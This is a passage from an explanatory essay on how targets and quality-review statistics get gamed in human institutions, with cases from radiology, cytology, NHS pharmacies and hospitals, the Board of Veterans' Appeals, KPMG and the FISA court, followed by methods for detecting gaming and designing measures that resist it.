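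The main harm is that a department loses its estimate of how often its radiologists are wrong. How much this matters depends on how good the estimate was. According to *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, scored review very rarely identified a poor performer. Even the outside panels had limited power to identify one. They found error rates from less than 1 percent to more than 7 percent, but with about 250 cases per radiologist, chance alone would produce rates from roughly 1 to 6 percent among 42 equally good radiologists.

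Some radiology practices use both random audits and peer learning. *Peer learning on a shoe string* (Haas, Mogel and Attaya, 2020) describes a Californian group that added a monthly peer learning conference to its existing random audit of 2 percent of cases. A committee of six judges the audited cases with the names removed, which makes it harder to favour a friend. The group kept the audit partly because accreditation rules at the time required random selection and scores for each radiologist. The American College of Radiology has since announced RADPEER QI, a successor to RADPEER that combines peer review with peer learning.

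### Rechecking cervical smears

American rules on cervical screening set both a sampling quota and a limit on how fast screeners may work. Laboratory staff examine smears under a microscope for abnormal cells, and a false negative can delay a woman's cancer treatment. The federal regulation 42 CFR 493.1274 requires laboratories to recheck at least 10 percent of the gynaecological cases that screeners have called negative.

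The rule deals with some of the weaknesses of RADPEER. The laboratory must select cases at random from the whole caseload and include patients at higher risk, so screeners can't fill the quota with the easiest slides. It must also recheck each selected case before reporting the result, which prevents a rush at the end of the quarter and allows the check to help the patient. The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed a standard that counts rechecked slides towards the checker's daily workload, so a laboratory can't add them after a full day of screening.

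The checker still knows that a colleague called the slide negative, and nearly all such slides really are negative, so the checker can easily stop looking carefully. The sample is also small for judging individual screeners. If a screener calls 5,000 slides negative in six months, the laboratory might recheck 500. A screener who missed an abnormality on 1 percent of those slides would have about 5 misses among the 500, and one who missed half as many would have 2 or 3. Chance often produces a difference that small. Yet the laboratory must use these results, together with a supervisor's review of other slides, to set each screener's workload limit at least every six months.

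No personal limit may exceed 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at all laboratories. Under the regulation, this is an absolute maximum that "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Reading 100 slides in an eight-hour day allows 4.8 minutes per slide. New York is stricter, with a limit of 80 gynaecological slides, or 6 minutes each, in revisions that the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed in August.

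The rule's wording shows that regulators foresaw a Goodhart effect, but it isn't evidence that laboratories treated 100 slides a day as a target. Official guidance to inspectors adds that not everyone can examine that many accurately. The ban on using the number as a target is hard to enforce because a manager can praise screeners who reach 100 without writing it down as a goal.

The counting rules would make a target for the number of patients screened more harmful. Some laboratories use automated systems that direct the screener to selected parts of a slide. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that if the screener sees nothing abnormal there, the slide counts as half a slide. Otherwise, the screener must examine the whole slide, and it counts as one and a half. This rule sensibly reflects the work involved and protects screeners from overload. But under such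 a target, each suspicious slide would use up the allowance for three negative ones. A screener with no suspicious slides could finish 200 patients a day, while one who examined 20 slides in full could finish only 160. The target could therefore be expected to put pressure on screeners to overlook doubtful cells, though this is only a prediction.

### When the reviews themselves become the product

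The cytology limit applies to work that patients need anyway, but a quota or payment for reviews can lead people to do reviews that nobody needs. In a Medicines Use Review, which involved no AI, a British pharmacist talked to a patient about their medicines and how they took them. The NHS paid £28 for each review, up to a yearly maximum of 400 reviews, or £11,200, per pharmacy.

In 2016 the Guardian alleged that managers at Boots, the largest British pharmacy chain, told staff to treat the yearly cap of 400 reviews per pharmacy as a target. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Claims that leading pharmacy chain conducts unnecessary MURs prompts call for review* reports that the newspaper also claimed managers encouraged pharmacists to review customers who didn't need it. Boots said it didn't recognise the claims. The chain had more than 2,500 pharmacies and could have earned about £28 million a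 year if all of them had reached the cap.

Pharmacists' accounts suggest that the pressure was common. In an online poll of 888 pharmacy staff, 66 percent said they felt pressed to do at least one review a day, whether or not it would help the patient, and 20 percent said they never felt pressed to do one (Chemist+Druggist, *Two-thirds of pharmacists under daily MUR target pressure*). A pharmacy open six days a week would have to average about 1.3 reviews a day to reach the annual cap of 400, so one a day is close to the rate needed if the cap were a target. Readers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer the poll, so the true share who felt pressed may be lower.

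Some pharmacists reported poor reviews as well as pressure. Chemist+Druggist's *Work pressures affect MUR quality for one in six readers* describes a survey of 1,292 pharmacy staff in late 2015, before the Guardian's allegations could have influenced their answers. About 16 percent said that emotional pressure at work led them to carry out poor-quality reviews of patients' medicines. That figure also covers a second NHS service, and workload may have caused some of the pressure. The evidence for gaming therefore consists of allegations and self-reports, with no independent check of which patients needed a review.

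A pharmacist who fills a quota badly has usually at least spoken to a patient, but workers can fill a quota of safety observations without watching anyone. In behaviour-based safety programmes, workers are supposed to watch colleagues do a task, note on a card whether they did it safely, and hand in a required number of cards. Faking the cards is common enough to have a name, "pencil whipping". Certainty Software, which sells safety software, describes employees who realise a few hours before the deadline that they are short of observations and quickly make some up.

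A mariner who posted *Behavior Based Safety Observations* on a seafarers' forum told their company's safety department that a card quota would probably lead people to invent observations, which would invalidate any trends the office saw in the data. Neither source gives a count of invented cards, and a software vendor has reason to stress the problem, so there is better evidence that people invent observations than of how often they do it.

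Invented cards could do more harm than missing ones, because a full set of cards describing safe behaviour gives the office a reason to look elsewhere for hazards, whereas an office with no cards from a ship knows that it has no information. Injury records are a partial check if the crew reports injuries honestly. If accidents increase while the cards still describe the same safe behaviour, the office has reason to send someone to watch the work.

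## Institutions that manage the statistic instead of the work

An organisation that reviews decisions usually has to account for its reviewing to an outside body, such as a regulator, a legislature or a court. Its managers can improve the figure they report without any reviewer working differently.

If an employer's reviewers decide 1,000 job applications and get 40 wrong, an honest report would put their accuracy at 96 percent. The employer can make the result look better in four ways. It can redefine an error, for example by counting only indisputable mistakes, which might leave 15 of the 40. It can choose a more flattering measure, such as how few rejected candidates won a legal claim. It can find out which 50 files an auditor will request and prepare only those. Or it can publish a figure that nobody outside can check because it has withheld or lost the data.

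Some of this can be innocent. A narrower definition of an error may be a better one, and personnel files are confidential for good reasons. A flattering figure alone therefore doesn't show that an organisation is gaming its measure. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals is the best-documented case, because researchers could test whether its review improved anything.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

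Veterans can appeal to the Board when the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refuses them disability payments or other benefits. A veteran who loses there can go to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of VA. The court can affirm the Board's decision, reverse it or, most often, remand the case, sending it back for the Board to decide again.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce remands. A team of full-time lawyers read a random selection of draft decisions before the Board issued them. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memo asking the judge to correct it.

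*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader, Ames and Marcus, 2019) tested the quality review program at the Board of Veterans' Appeals with records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when 5 to 10 percent of draft decisions went to review. David Ames had been the Board's chief of quality review.

Random selection made it possible to draw a causal conclusion. If managers had picked the drafts, they might have sent the hardest ones to review, and the court would then have remanded reviewed decisions more often even if the review had improved them. With random selection and this many cases, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have had much the same mix of injuries, judges and lawyers. The only systematic difference was that a quality reviewer had read one group, so any consistent difference in later outcomes would be an effect of the review.

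The Board selected every 20th original decision and every 10th decision on a case the court had sent back, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (2005), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. This works much like random selection as long as nobody can arrange which cases get picked. Because the Board selected returned cases at twice the rate of original ones, a fair comparison has to look at the two kinds separately.

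Ho and colleagues found that the review had no appreciable effect on whether veterans appealed a decision or whether the court remanded it.

The study was large enough to detect a modest benefit. Five percent of 600,000 cases is 30,000 reviewed decisions, and if veterans appealed 8 percent of them, the court would have received 2,400 appeals. The remand rate in a group that size would typically vary by about 1 percentage point by chance. If reviewers objected to 6 percent of drafts, and their corrections prevented every remand those drafts would have caused, the rate would have fallen by 4 or 5 points.

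Reviewers left more than nine in ten drafts unchanged, so the remand rate could hardly have fallen much further. Recording more errors would have given them more chances to prevent remands, but it would also have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was ineffective "likely by design", because the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, arguing that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

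The evidence about motive is weaker than the evidence about effect because it comes from documents and interviews rather than the random comparison. Ames knew the programme from the inside, but he had also designed a pilot of a different approach at the Board, and the second article bases its proposals on that pilot.

The comparison also can't measure deterrence. A judge who knows that any draft may go to review might write all of them more carefully, which would improve both groups equally. The comparison shows that reviewing a decision did not make that decision better, but not whether the Board's decisions would have been worse without the programme. The remand rates give little reason for optimism on that point.

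### Why a decision could pass review and still come back

For over a decade the Board reported that between 91 and 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had passed, the court remanded nearly three quarters of them, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a research summary from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

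The two figures don't contradict each other, because they have different denominators. Suppose the Board makes 10,000 decisions, reviewers would pass 94 percent of them, veterans appeal 8 percent of those, and the court remands three quarters of the appeals.

| Group | Decisions |
|---|---|
| All decisions | 10,000 |
| Decisions the reviewers would pass | 9,400 |
| Passed decisions that veterans appeal | 752 |
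| Passed decisions that the court then remands | 564 |

The accuracy rate is 9,400 out of 10,000, and the remand rate is 564 out of 752. Both can be correct, because the 752 appealed cases are not typical. Someone who has won everything they asked for has no reason to appeal, and a lawyer is more likely to take a case that contains a mistake.

The Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, made a similar point at a congressional hearing in November 2023 (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). The Board picks cases for review before anyone knows the result, so its sample includes grants, denials and cases it returns to VA for more work, while the court sees only cases in which the Board refused something.

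The gap between the figures therefore doesn't reveal the Board's true error rate. In the example, 88 percent of all decisions would meet the court's standard if every unappealed decision was sound, but only about 24 percent would if the unappealed decisions were as faulty as the appealed ones. The true share is probably somewhere between, but these two rates aren't enough to narrow it down.

A better comparison uses the same decisions for both the Board's reviewers and the court. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR opinion article by Ho and David Marcus, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning in the same decisions only one sixth as often as the court did. The choice of cases can't explain that difference. Part of it may be due to the veterans' lawyers, who point out faults to the court, whereas the reviewers had to find them unaided. But a review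 meant to predict remands should come closer to the court's findings.

The accuracy rate also barely changed when the Board began deciding many more cases. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62 percent, and reported 94 percent accuracy for 2018. Extra staff may account for some of the increase. But about 100 of the Board's lawyers had told Congress in 2017 that they had lost confidence in its management, partly because higher quotas kept them from deciding cases accurately. VA's general counsel had questioned the accuracy rate in 2010 because the court was sending so many cases back.

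### How the definition of an error changed

The accuracy rate is hard to describe simply as a trick, given the history of the Board's definition. In the programme's early years, a decision failed if it had a single fault in any of six areas, including format, so a spelling mistake could count as much as a missed piece of evidence. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) concluded that the Board was understating its accuracy. The Board had reported 87 percent for the 2001 fiscal year, and the figure rose to 92 percent when it left out format errors at GAO's request.

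GAO recommended counting only errors that would be expected to lead the court to reverse or remand a decision. This was reasonable because a rate that combines grammatical and legal errors can hide serious mistakes, and the VA offices that make the original decisions on claims had already stopped counting minor errors. VA agreed and said the Board would keep tracking every error but exclude minor ones from the calculation.

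The new definition came at a convenient time for the Board, which had missed its accuracy goal in each of the three previous years. The goal for 2001 was 90 percent. Under the new definition, the Board reported 93 percent for 2004, a six-point rise. The change in definition could explain about five of those points. But an outside auditor had proposed the change, so the Board's decision to adopt it isn't evidence of gaming.

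| Fiscal year | What counted as an error | Reported accuracy | What the court did with appealed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Any fault in six areas, including format | 87% | Remanded or reversed 67% of those it decided on the merits (1999–2000) |
| 2004 | Faults likely to lead to a remand or reversal | 93% | Remanded or reversed 88% of those it decided on the merits (2003–2004) |
| 2022 | "Undebatable" faults | 91.9% (newer type of appeal) | Remanded about 80% of all appealed decisions |

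The court's figures don't prove that decisions got worse between 2001 and 2004. As the Board has pointed out, the court can send a decision back because the law has changed, even if the decision followed the law when it was made.

GAO's recommendation relied on the reviewers to recognise which faults the court would act on. The Board could have checked whether they did by comparing their verdicts with the court's rulings on the same decisions. In that comparison, the reviewers found one sixth as many cases of defective reasoning as the court did.

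By 2023 the Board described the standard differently. Curda (2023) testified for GAO in *VA Disability Benefits* that the reviewers looked for errors they considered "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' discretion. A reviewer who suspected an error took it to a meeting, where the team's chief and a majority of its lawyers had to agree that it met the Board's definition.

A standard limited to undebatable errors protects judges from colleagues who simply disagree with them, but it will tend to miss the fault the court finds most often, inadequate explanation. That fault accounts for about three quarters of the reasons for remands in the Board's records. Whether an explanation is adequate is usually open to debate, and Board officials themselves called the requirement subjective.

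The requirement that judges explain their decisions may sometimes be a technicality. Arnold told Congress about a veteran who had agreed at a hearing to the form of full disability rating the judge offered. The veteran's lawyers appealed twice, and the court twice sent the case back for more explanation, but the rating stayed the same. But when a judge doesn't explain why they rejected a piece of medical evidence, the court can't tell whether they considered it.

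### Three success rates from one year of rulings

The Board also chose what to count when it described the court's rulings. Its chairman wrote in the 2022 annual report that when judges ruled on the merits, they affirmed at least 95 percent of Board decisions and reversed less than 5 percent. At the 2023 hearing, Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, called this misleading because it left out remands. When Stolz included them, the share affirmed fell to about 27 percent. The subcommittee's chairman, Morgan Luttrell, said that, according to the court, only 5 percent of the denials veterans had appealed were legally correct.

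All three appear to start from the same 411 decisions that the court affirmed that year.

| Who used the figure | Share affirmed | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The Board's chairman | At least 95% | Decisions that judges affirmed or reversed outright |
| Stolz | About 27% | Decisions that judges affirmed or at least partly set aside |
| Luttrell | 5% | Apparently, all the appeals the court dealt with |

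The Board's figure leaves out the most common way for a veteran to win. Luttrell's counts every returned case as a Board error, although in most of them no judge had ruled on the decision. Arnold said that lawyers for VA and the veteran agree to send back 78 percent of appeals before a judge sees them, and compared these agreements to legal settlements. Stolz's figure is the most informative about cases that reached a judge, but it doesn't describe the Board's decisions as a whole.

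People disagree about how much fault the agreed remands show. Court officials told GAO that VA generally acknowledges an error or a need for more information in such an agreement. Arnold replied that few of the veterans end up with higher payments, while their lawyers collect $45 million to $50 million a year in fees, mostly from remands. A congressman countered that something changes after 69 percent of remands. Arnold objected that this analysis included changes made up to three years later, when the case might look quite different.

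VA has an interest in making remands look like formalities, and the law firms earn money from them. Either way, the share of cases that come back has stayed high. CCK Law, Stolz's firm, puts it at about 80 percent in *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*.

Arnold also noted that the Board's reviewers find errors in about 5 or 6 percent of cases and that veterans appeal about 8 percent, and said the two figures track each other. But the two need not be connected. A low appeal rate is weak evidence that the decisions were right, since veterans may decide not to appeal because they won, have no lawyer or are worn out after years of waiting.

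### Lost data and a new name

The accuracy rate would have been hard to check in 2023. Curda reported that one official identified the data and calculated the rate, with no written procedures and no one checking the result. For the newer type of appeal, the official did this by hand from two sources.

GAO asked for the raw counts behind four years of published rates, but the Board had lost the counts for 2019 and 2020. Staff tried to reconstruct them from old memos and emails, but the reconstructed data gave different accuracy rates from the ones the Board had supplied. The Board also gave GAO two lists of individual errors. One had 208 errors for 2020 and the other had 199, and nobody could explain the difference.

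This looks more like carelessness than concealment. The discrepancies in the lists were small, and officials admitted the weaknesses. The Board's sampling was also good enough to estimate its yearly rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But Congress was relying on a number that its own auditors couldn't reproduce for two of the four years.

The Board didn't know whether judges corrected the errors its reviewers found, either. In 2022 the reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 draft decisions in the newer type of appeal. The Board decided 23,529 such appeals that year, so at the same error rate about 1,900 decisions would have been faulty, even by the Board's own standard. If judges had corrected all 144, more than 1,700 would still have reached veterans. Checking a sample can't fix many errors directly. It is mainly useful for measuring errors so the Board can decide what training judges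 need, and a lenient definition of error makes it less useful for that.

The Board has since changed its procedures. Under written rules from December 2024, described in GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023, since updated online), a budget official certifies the calculation and the Board stores the error data securely. The rules also rename the "accuracy rate" a "quality assurance rate". The new name is more honest because it is a weaker claim, but the change doesn't bring the definition of an error any closer to the court's.

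The rules also created a "compliance rate," which the Board calculates from judges' answers to error memos. A judge now has ten days after receiving a memo to say whether they will make the correction. Officials told GAO that compliance has been high. Asking judges is better than not asking, but the rate is based on what they say they have done or will do. If it became part of a judge's appraisal, the easiest way to raise it would be to agree with every memo, including mistaken ones. This is a prediction, and no source reports that it has happened.

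Two other changes make more use of the court's rulings as an independent outcome. Judges now receive a monthly report of their decisions that the court has sent back, and officials say that the case software returns each of these cases to the judge who signed the decision. The Board still rejects GAO's advice to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. It argues that judges must be free from pressure and that the facts of each case differ. GAO replies that a study could reveal shared misunderstandings of the law without forcing anyone to change a decision.

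### KPMG and the list of audits

An organisation that knows which cases an inspector will choose can improve its inspection results without changing any definitions. The accounting firm KPMG exploited advance knowledge of which of its audits would be inspected by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator that inspects audits of listed companies. The board inspects only a small share of a large firm's audits each year. Neither the audits nor the inspections relied on AI recommendations.

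KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections, and its leaders wanted better results. In 2015 it hired an official from the audit regulator, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the inspectors planned to examine. Contacts still at the regulator supplied more for the next two years. The Securities and Exchange Commission found in 2019 that senior KPMG staff had used this information to have colleagues review audits selected for inspection and revise the working papers after the firm had issued its audit reports. KPMG admitted the facts and paid a $50 million penalty.

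Suppose a firm carries out 1,000 audits a year and 400 of them have serious faults. Inspectors who chose 50 at random would expect to find about 20 faulty ones. If the firm learns which 50 they have chosen and repairs 15 of the 20 before the inspection, the inspectors will find only 5 and estimate that 10 percent of the firm's audits are faulty. The true figure has fallen only from 40 percent to 38.5. The repairs are real and may benefit the clients concerned, but the sample no longer represents the other 950 audits.

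The Commission also found that KPMG auditors had cheated on internal training tests. Some shared answers, while others changed server settings to lower the pass mark, and a few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Lowering the pass mark was a crude way to redefine an error, and the auditors had no legitimate reason to do it.

The gaming at KPMG is documented, whereas the criticisms of the Veterans' Board depend on inferring a motive from statistics. It came to light after a KPMG partner reported having advance notice of an inspection. If a regulator asked an organisation that uses AI for the records of 50 human reviews, the organisation could do something similar by adding missing reasons to those 50 before handing them over, though this remains a prediction.

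### The surveillance court's count of changes

An organisation accused of rubber-stamping may respond with a new statistic. One example from outside AI is the dispute over the statistics of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether American agencies may carry out surveillance for national security, such as monitoring a suspected spy's phone. Its judges normally hear only from the government.

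In 2012 the government made 1,789 applications for electronic surveillance. The court denied none of them and modified 40, or about 2 percent. When Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance in June 2013, critics cited these figures as proof that the court approved whatever it received.

The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the published figures covered only final applications, and that the government often altered or withdrew a request after learning that a judge was unlikely to approve it. The court had begun to count such changes, excluding corrections of typing errors. In October 2013, Walton reported that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted between July and September had undergone substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions.

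The new figure is more than ten times the old one, mainly because it counts a different thing. There is a good case for the new figure, because the official count omits rewrites made before the final application, just as a count of overrides omits the remarks that Virginia's pretrial officers write instead of overriding. If such rewrites are common, the old 2 percent seriously understated the court's influence.

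The critics also had reason to doubt the figure. The court decided which changes were substantive, outsiders couldn't read the applications, and the count covered only three months. The count began after the criticism, when the judges knew the result would interest Congress. A change that sharply limited whom an agency could monitor would have counted the same as one that clarified a paragraph. The statistic is contested, but there is no evidence that judges gamed it by asking for changes to raise the figure, or that they miscounted.

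Like any override rate, the count doesn't show how many mistakes the judges missed. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The court had approved all four applications. Its judges could not have corrected for information the FBI had left out, no matter how many other changes they asked for.

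## When targets help, and how to set them with less gaming

The best evidence that a target can improve work even while people game it comes from English hospitals. In 2000, patients in England's National Health Service (NHS) could wait up to 18 months for a planned operation. The government announced it would cut this limit in stages, to six months by the end of 2005. From 2001 it also gave each hospital a public rating of zero to three stars, based largely on a few key targets, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs. These targets didn't involve AI or the review of decisions, but a hospital, like a reviewer with an override target, could improve either the work itself or only the number.

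### How English hospitals gamed their targets

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this system "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet factory planning. Many of their examples concern when timing starts and stops. Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes, and inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in that category and others more than half.

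Emergency departments had to treat, admit or discharge nearly all patients within four hours. Some kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the limit. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance. Another target required a bed within 12 hours for anyone admitted as an emergency, and one response was to put trolleys in hallways and count them as beds.

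In the most harmful case, a hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how common gaming was, because nobody had systematically audited the data. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had done it. They concluded that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real.

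### Whether patients really waited less

Scotland offered a way to find out. It had shared England's health policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service. It kept a maximum waiting time, but it didn't publish each hospital's results or threaten managers' jobs. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, estimated the effect of the English policy as

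effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes anything that changed equally in both countries. By this estimate, the policy cut the share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months by about 20 percent, and the share who had waited more than a year by about 60 percent.

English hospitals had a reason to manipulate the official waiting list figures. Propper and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with hospital discharge records, which neither government used to judge waiting times, and got similar results. Scotland's official figures were the more flattering, because they left out patients who had postponed treatment or whose cases had low priority. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 percent of the people waiting.

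Hospitals could still have shortened waits by letting other care get worse. Propper, Sutton and colleagues used the same comparison to check for this in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2008).

| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for a planned operation | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that 90 percent of patients stayed within | 55 days shorter |
| Planned admissions | Up about 11% |
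| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Length of hospital stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack | 2.1 percentage points lower |

Propper and colleagues also found signs of gaming. Hospitals could suspend patients who weren't ready for treatment, which stopped their waiting time from counting, or remove them from the list. When the share of a hospital's patients who were about to exceed the limit rose by one percentage point, its suspensions rose by about 2 percent and its removals by nearly 3 percent. They think this was either better management of the lists or too rare to affect patients' health overall. But they acknowledge that their measures cover only treated patients, and so would miss anyone who came off the list and never had the operation.

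The death rates would also not include someone who went blind waiting for a follow-up appointment. Both accounts can therefore be right. The average patient gained from the targets, and some patients were seriously harmed by the way hospitals met them.

The four-hour limit in emergency departments had similarly mixed effects. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in visits ending right at four hours. They estimated how long visits would have lasted without the limit, and concluded that it shortened them by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people, apparently in some cases only to meet the limit. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among the affected patients.

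Deaths fell most where the limit had shortened waits most, which suggests that faster treatment saved lives. The estimate assumes that the patients whom staff hurried through before the limit were otherwise similar to those they didn't hurry. Gruber and colleagues tested this using patients' recorded characteristics and found little difference, but doctors may notice things that the records don't include.

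### Why the hospital targets worked

The most important reason is probably that patients care about waiting times for their own sake. If a manager shortens waits only to keep a job, the patients still benefit. Override rates and review times are different, since a reviewer who changes more recommendations or keeps files open longer doesn't necessarily help anyone affected by the decisions. Bevan and Hood use an older distinction between "dials", which measure performance well, and "tin openers", which only show where to investigate, and all three numbers in the hiring reviewer's log are tin openers.

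Hospitals also had the means to do better. Health spending was rising, and when Propper and colleagues allowed for spending or staffing, the estimated effect of the policy generally shrank but didn't disappear. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* likewise associates the shorter waits of the 2000s with several measures, including an increased supply of care. England still has a target for 92 percent of patients to start treatment within 18 weeks. But according to Kirby (2026), *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, the NHS hasn't met it for about a decade, and only about 65 percent of waits are now that short. Similarly, an employer who demands more careful review without reducing the caseload leaves reviewers with few honest ways to comply.

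The waiting-time limit for planned operations also fell every year on a schedule the government had announced in advance. A hospital that let patients wait until just before one year's limit would have had many patients about to exceed the next year's. Propper and colleagues found no pile-up of patients just under the limit, and suggest that the schedule encouraged hospitals to reorganise instead of looking for quick fixes. Most override bands and minimum review times are fixed, like the four-hour limit, so there is more reason to expect a pile-up with them.

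Propper and colleagues can't separate the effect of the targets from that of the sanctions and publicity, since England introduced them together. Their results are therefore evidence only for well-funded targets with serious consequences. In the review of automated decisions, the closest equivalent might be a limit on how long people wait for an answer when they challenge a decision. The people waiting want a quick answer, and the employer can provide it by hiring more reviewers. Even this target would need a check on the quality of the answers.

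### Signs of gaming in review data

An organisation can look for a pile-up in its own records. Suppose an office tells its reviewers to spend at least two minutes on every review, but the software doesn't enforce the rule. The invented review times below cover 1,000 reviews from before the rule and 1,000 from after it.

| Recorded review time | Reviews before the rule | Reviews after the rule |
|---|---|---|
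| Under 90 seconds | 480 | 310 |
| 90–119 seconds | 150 | 40 |
| 120–129 seconds | 45 | 290 |
| 130–139 seconds | 42 | 65 |
| 140–149 seconds | 39 | 42 |
| 150 seconds or more | 244 | 253 |

After the rule, 280 more reviews last at least two minutes, and 245 of those are in the first ten seconds past that mark. If reviewers had started reading more carefully, some files would have taken them two and a half minutes and others four, so the increase would be more spread out. An analyst with no data from before the rule could still notice the problem, because the two rows above 130 seconds suggest that the 120–129 row should have roughly 50 to 90 reviews, not 290.

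The pile-up shows that reviewers responded to the limit, but not whether they spent the extra time reading. People who enter their own times may round to two minutes, in which case there should also be smaller spikes at three and four minutes. The emergency department data had a huge spike, and the limit there seems to have saved lives.

To find out whether the rule helped, the office could have someone independently recheck random samples from all the reviews in each period. It shouldn't compare only the reviews that lasted 120 to 129 seconds, because most of those would have been shorter under the old system and they may be easier cases. If reviewers miss as many errors as before, the extra time didn't help, whether or not anyone was idling.

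Second checks can also pile up just before a deadline. A reviewer who does second checks at an even pace, 60 a quarter, will do about 5 in the last five working days. If the log shows 40, the office should compare the checks done in the rush with the earlier ones. A drop in the number of checks just after the deadline would suggest that people had done work early to meet it. But a late rush may be harmless if the cases arrived late.

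The most informative sign of a Goodhart effect is a targeted number that improves while an independent outcome doesn't, as when the Board of Veterans' Appeals reported high accuracy while a court kept sending its decisions back. Bevan and Hood compare official emergency department records with patient surveys. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had.

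Patients may misremember, or start counting earlier than the hospital does, so the gap alone doesn't prove that hospitals falsified times. Two years earlier, only 69 percent of patients had reported a visit of less than four hours, so visits were probably getting shorter even if the official figure exaggerated how short they were.

None of these tests can prove that an organisation isn't gaming its targets. Hospitals suspended and removed patients from waiting lists without causing a spike at the limit, and a reviewer who makes a few arbitrary overrides every week wouldn't cause one either.

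### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim discusses several ways to design measures that are hard to game, including secrecy. If reviewers know that their job is to catch wrong recommendations but don't know which figures their manager will examine, they can't aim for a particular figure. Exams work this way, since students know the subject but not the questions. But secrecy makes it hard for reviewers to learn from their results or dispute them, and they may stop trusting a manager who judges them by hidden rules. It also tends to wear off, because after a few appraisals reviewers can guess what the manager looked at. Manheim therefore considers secret measures most useful when an organisation uses them once and then changes them.

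Randomisation makes gaming any one measure less rewarding, because everyone knows the possible measures but chance determines which will count or how much. But two equally good reviewers can get different results because of the draw, which seems unfair, and the draw may give most weight to the least important measure. An organisation can reduce the unfairness by scoring every reviewer against the same standard and randomly choosing which cases to examine.

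Diversification means using several measures at once. A manager who looks at overrides, review times and the results of second checks will notice when someone overrides a lot but corrects few errors. The extra measures take time to collect and can leave reviewers unsure what to focus on. They also add little protection if people can game them all in the same way. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects when its pupils are cheating on the tests. A reviewer who clicks through files at random can still have a moderate override rate, open a reasonable number of attachments and paste in a reason for every decision.

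A manager can also choose the measure after the work is done, which Manheim calls post hoc specification. A manager who finds that review times cluster at two minutes could then ignore review times that quarter. But this discretion would also let managers choose whichever figure makes a favourite look good. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to dropping or reweighting measures from a list that everyone has seen, and having an uninvolved third party make it. Reviewers would still not learn how they had done until the end of the period.

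Bevan and Hood propose a compromise between openness and secrecy, in which people learn the procedure in advance and the details afterwards. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or exactly what speed triggers them. A review office could announce that it will recheck 50 of each reviewer's cases a year and explain how it will select them, but reveal which cases it chose only after checking them.

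An office can also test a measure before introducing it. Manheim recommends "pre-gaming", in which people look for ways to exploit a proposed measure. Reviewers would be good at this, and a manager could ask them how they would meet a 10 percent override rate without reading anything.

### When a vague scoring rule works

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, shows when it helps to keep incentives vague. Their mathematical model, which isn't about AI, has a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier and an employer who doesn't.

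As a simplified example, suppose a reviewer has ten hours to divide between loan applications and benefit claims, and catches one error an hour in either. The employer pays £10 for each error caught, but only in one type of case. If the reviewer knows that loans count, they will spend all ten hours on loans and earn £100. If the employer will instead toss a coin afterwards to decide which type counts, ten hours on loans will earn either £100 or nothing, while five hours on each type will earn £50 for certain.

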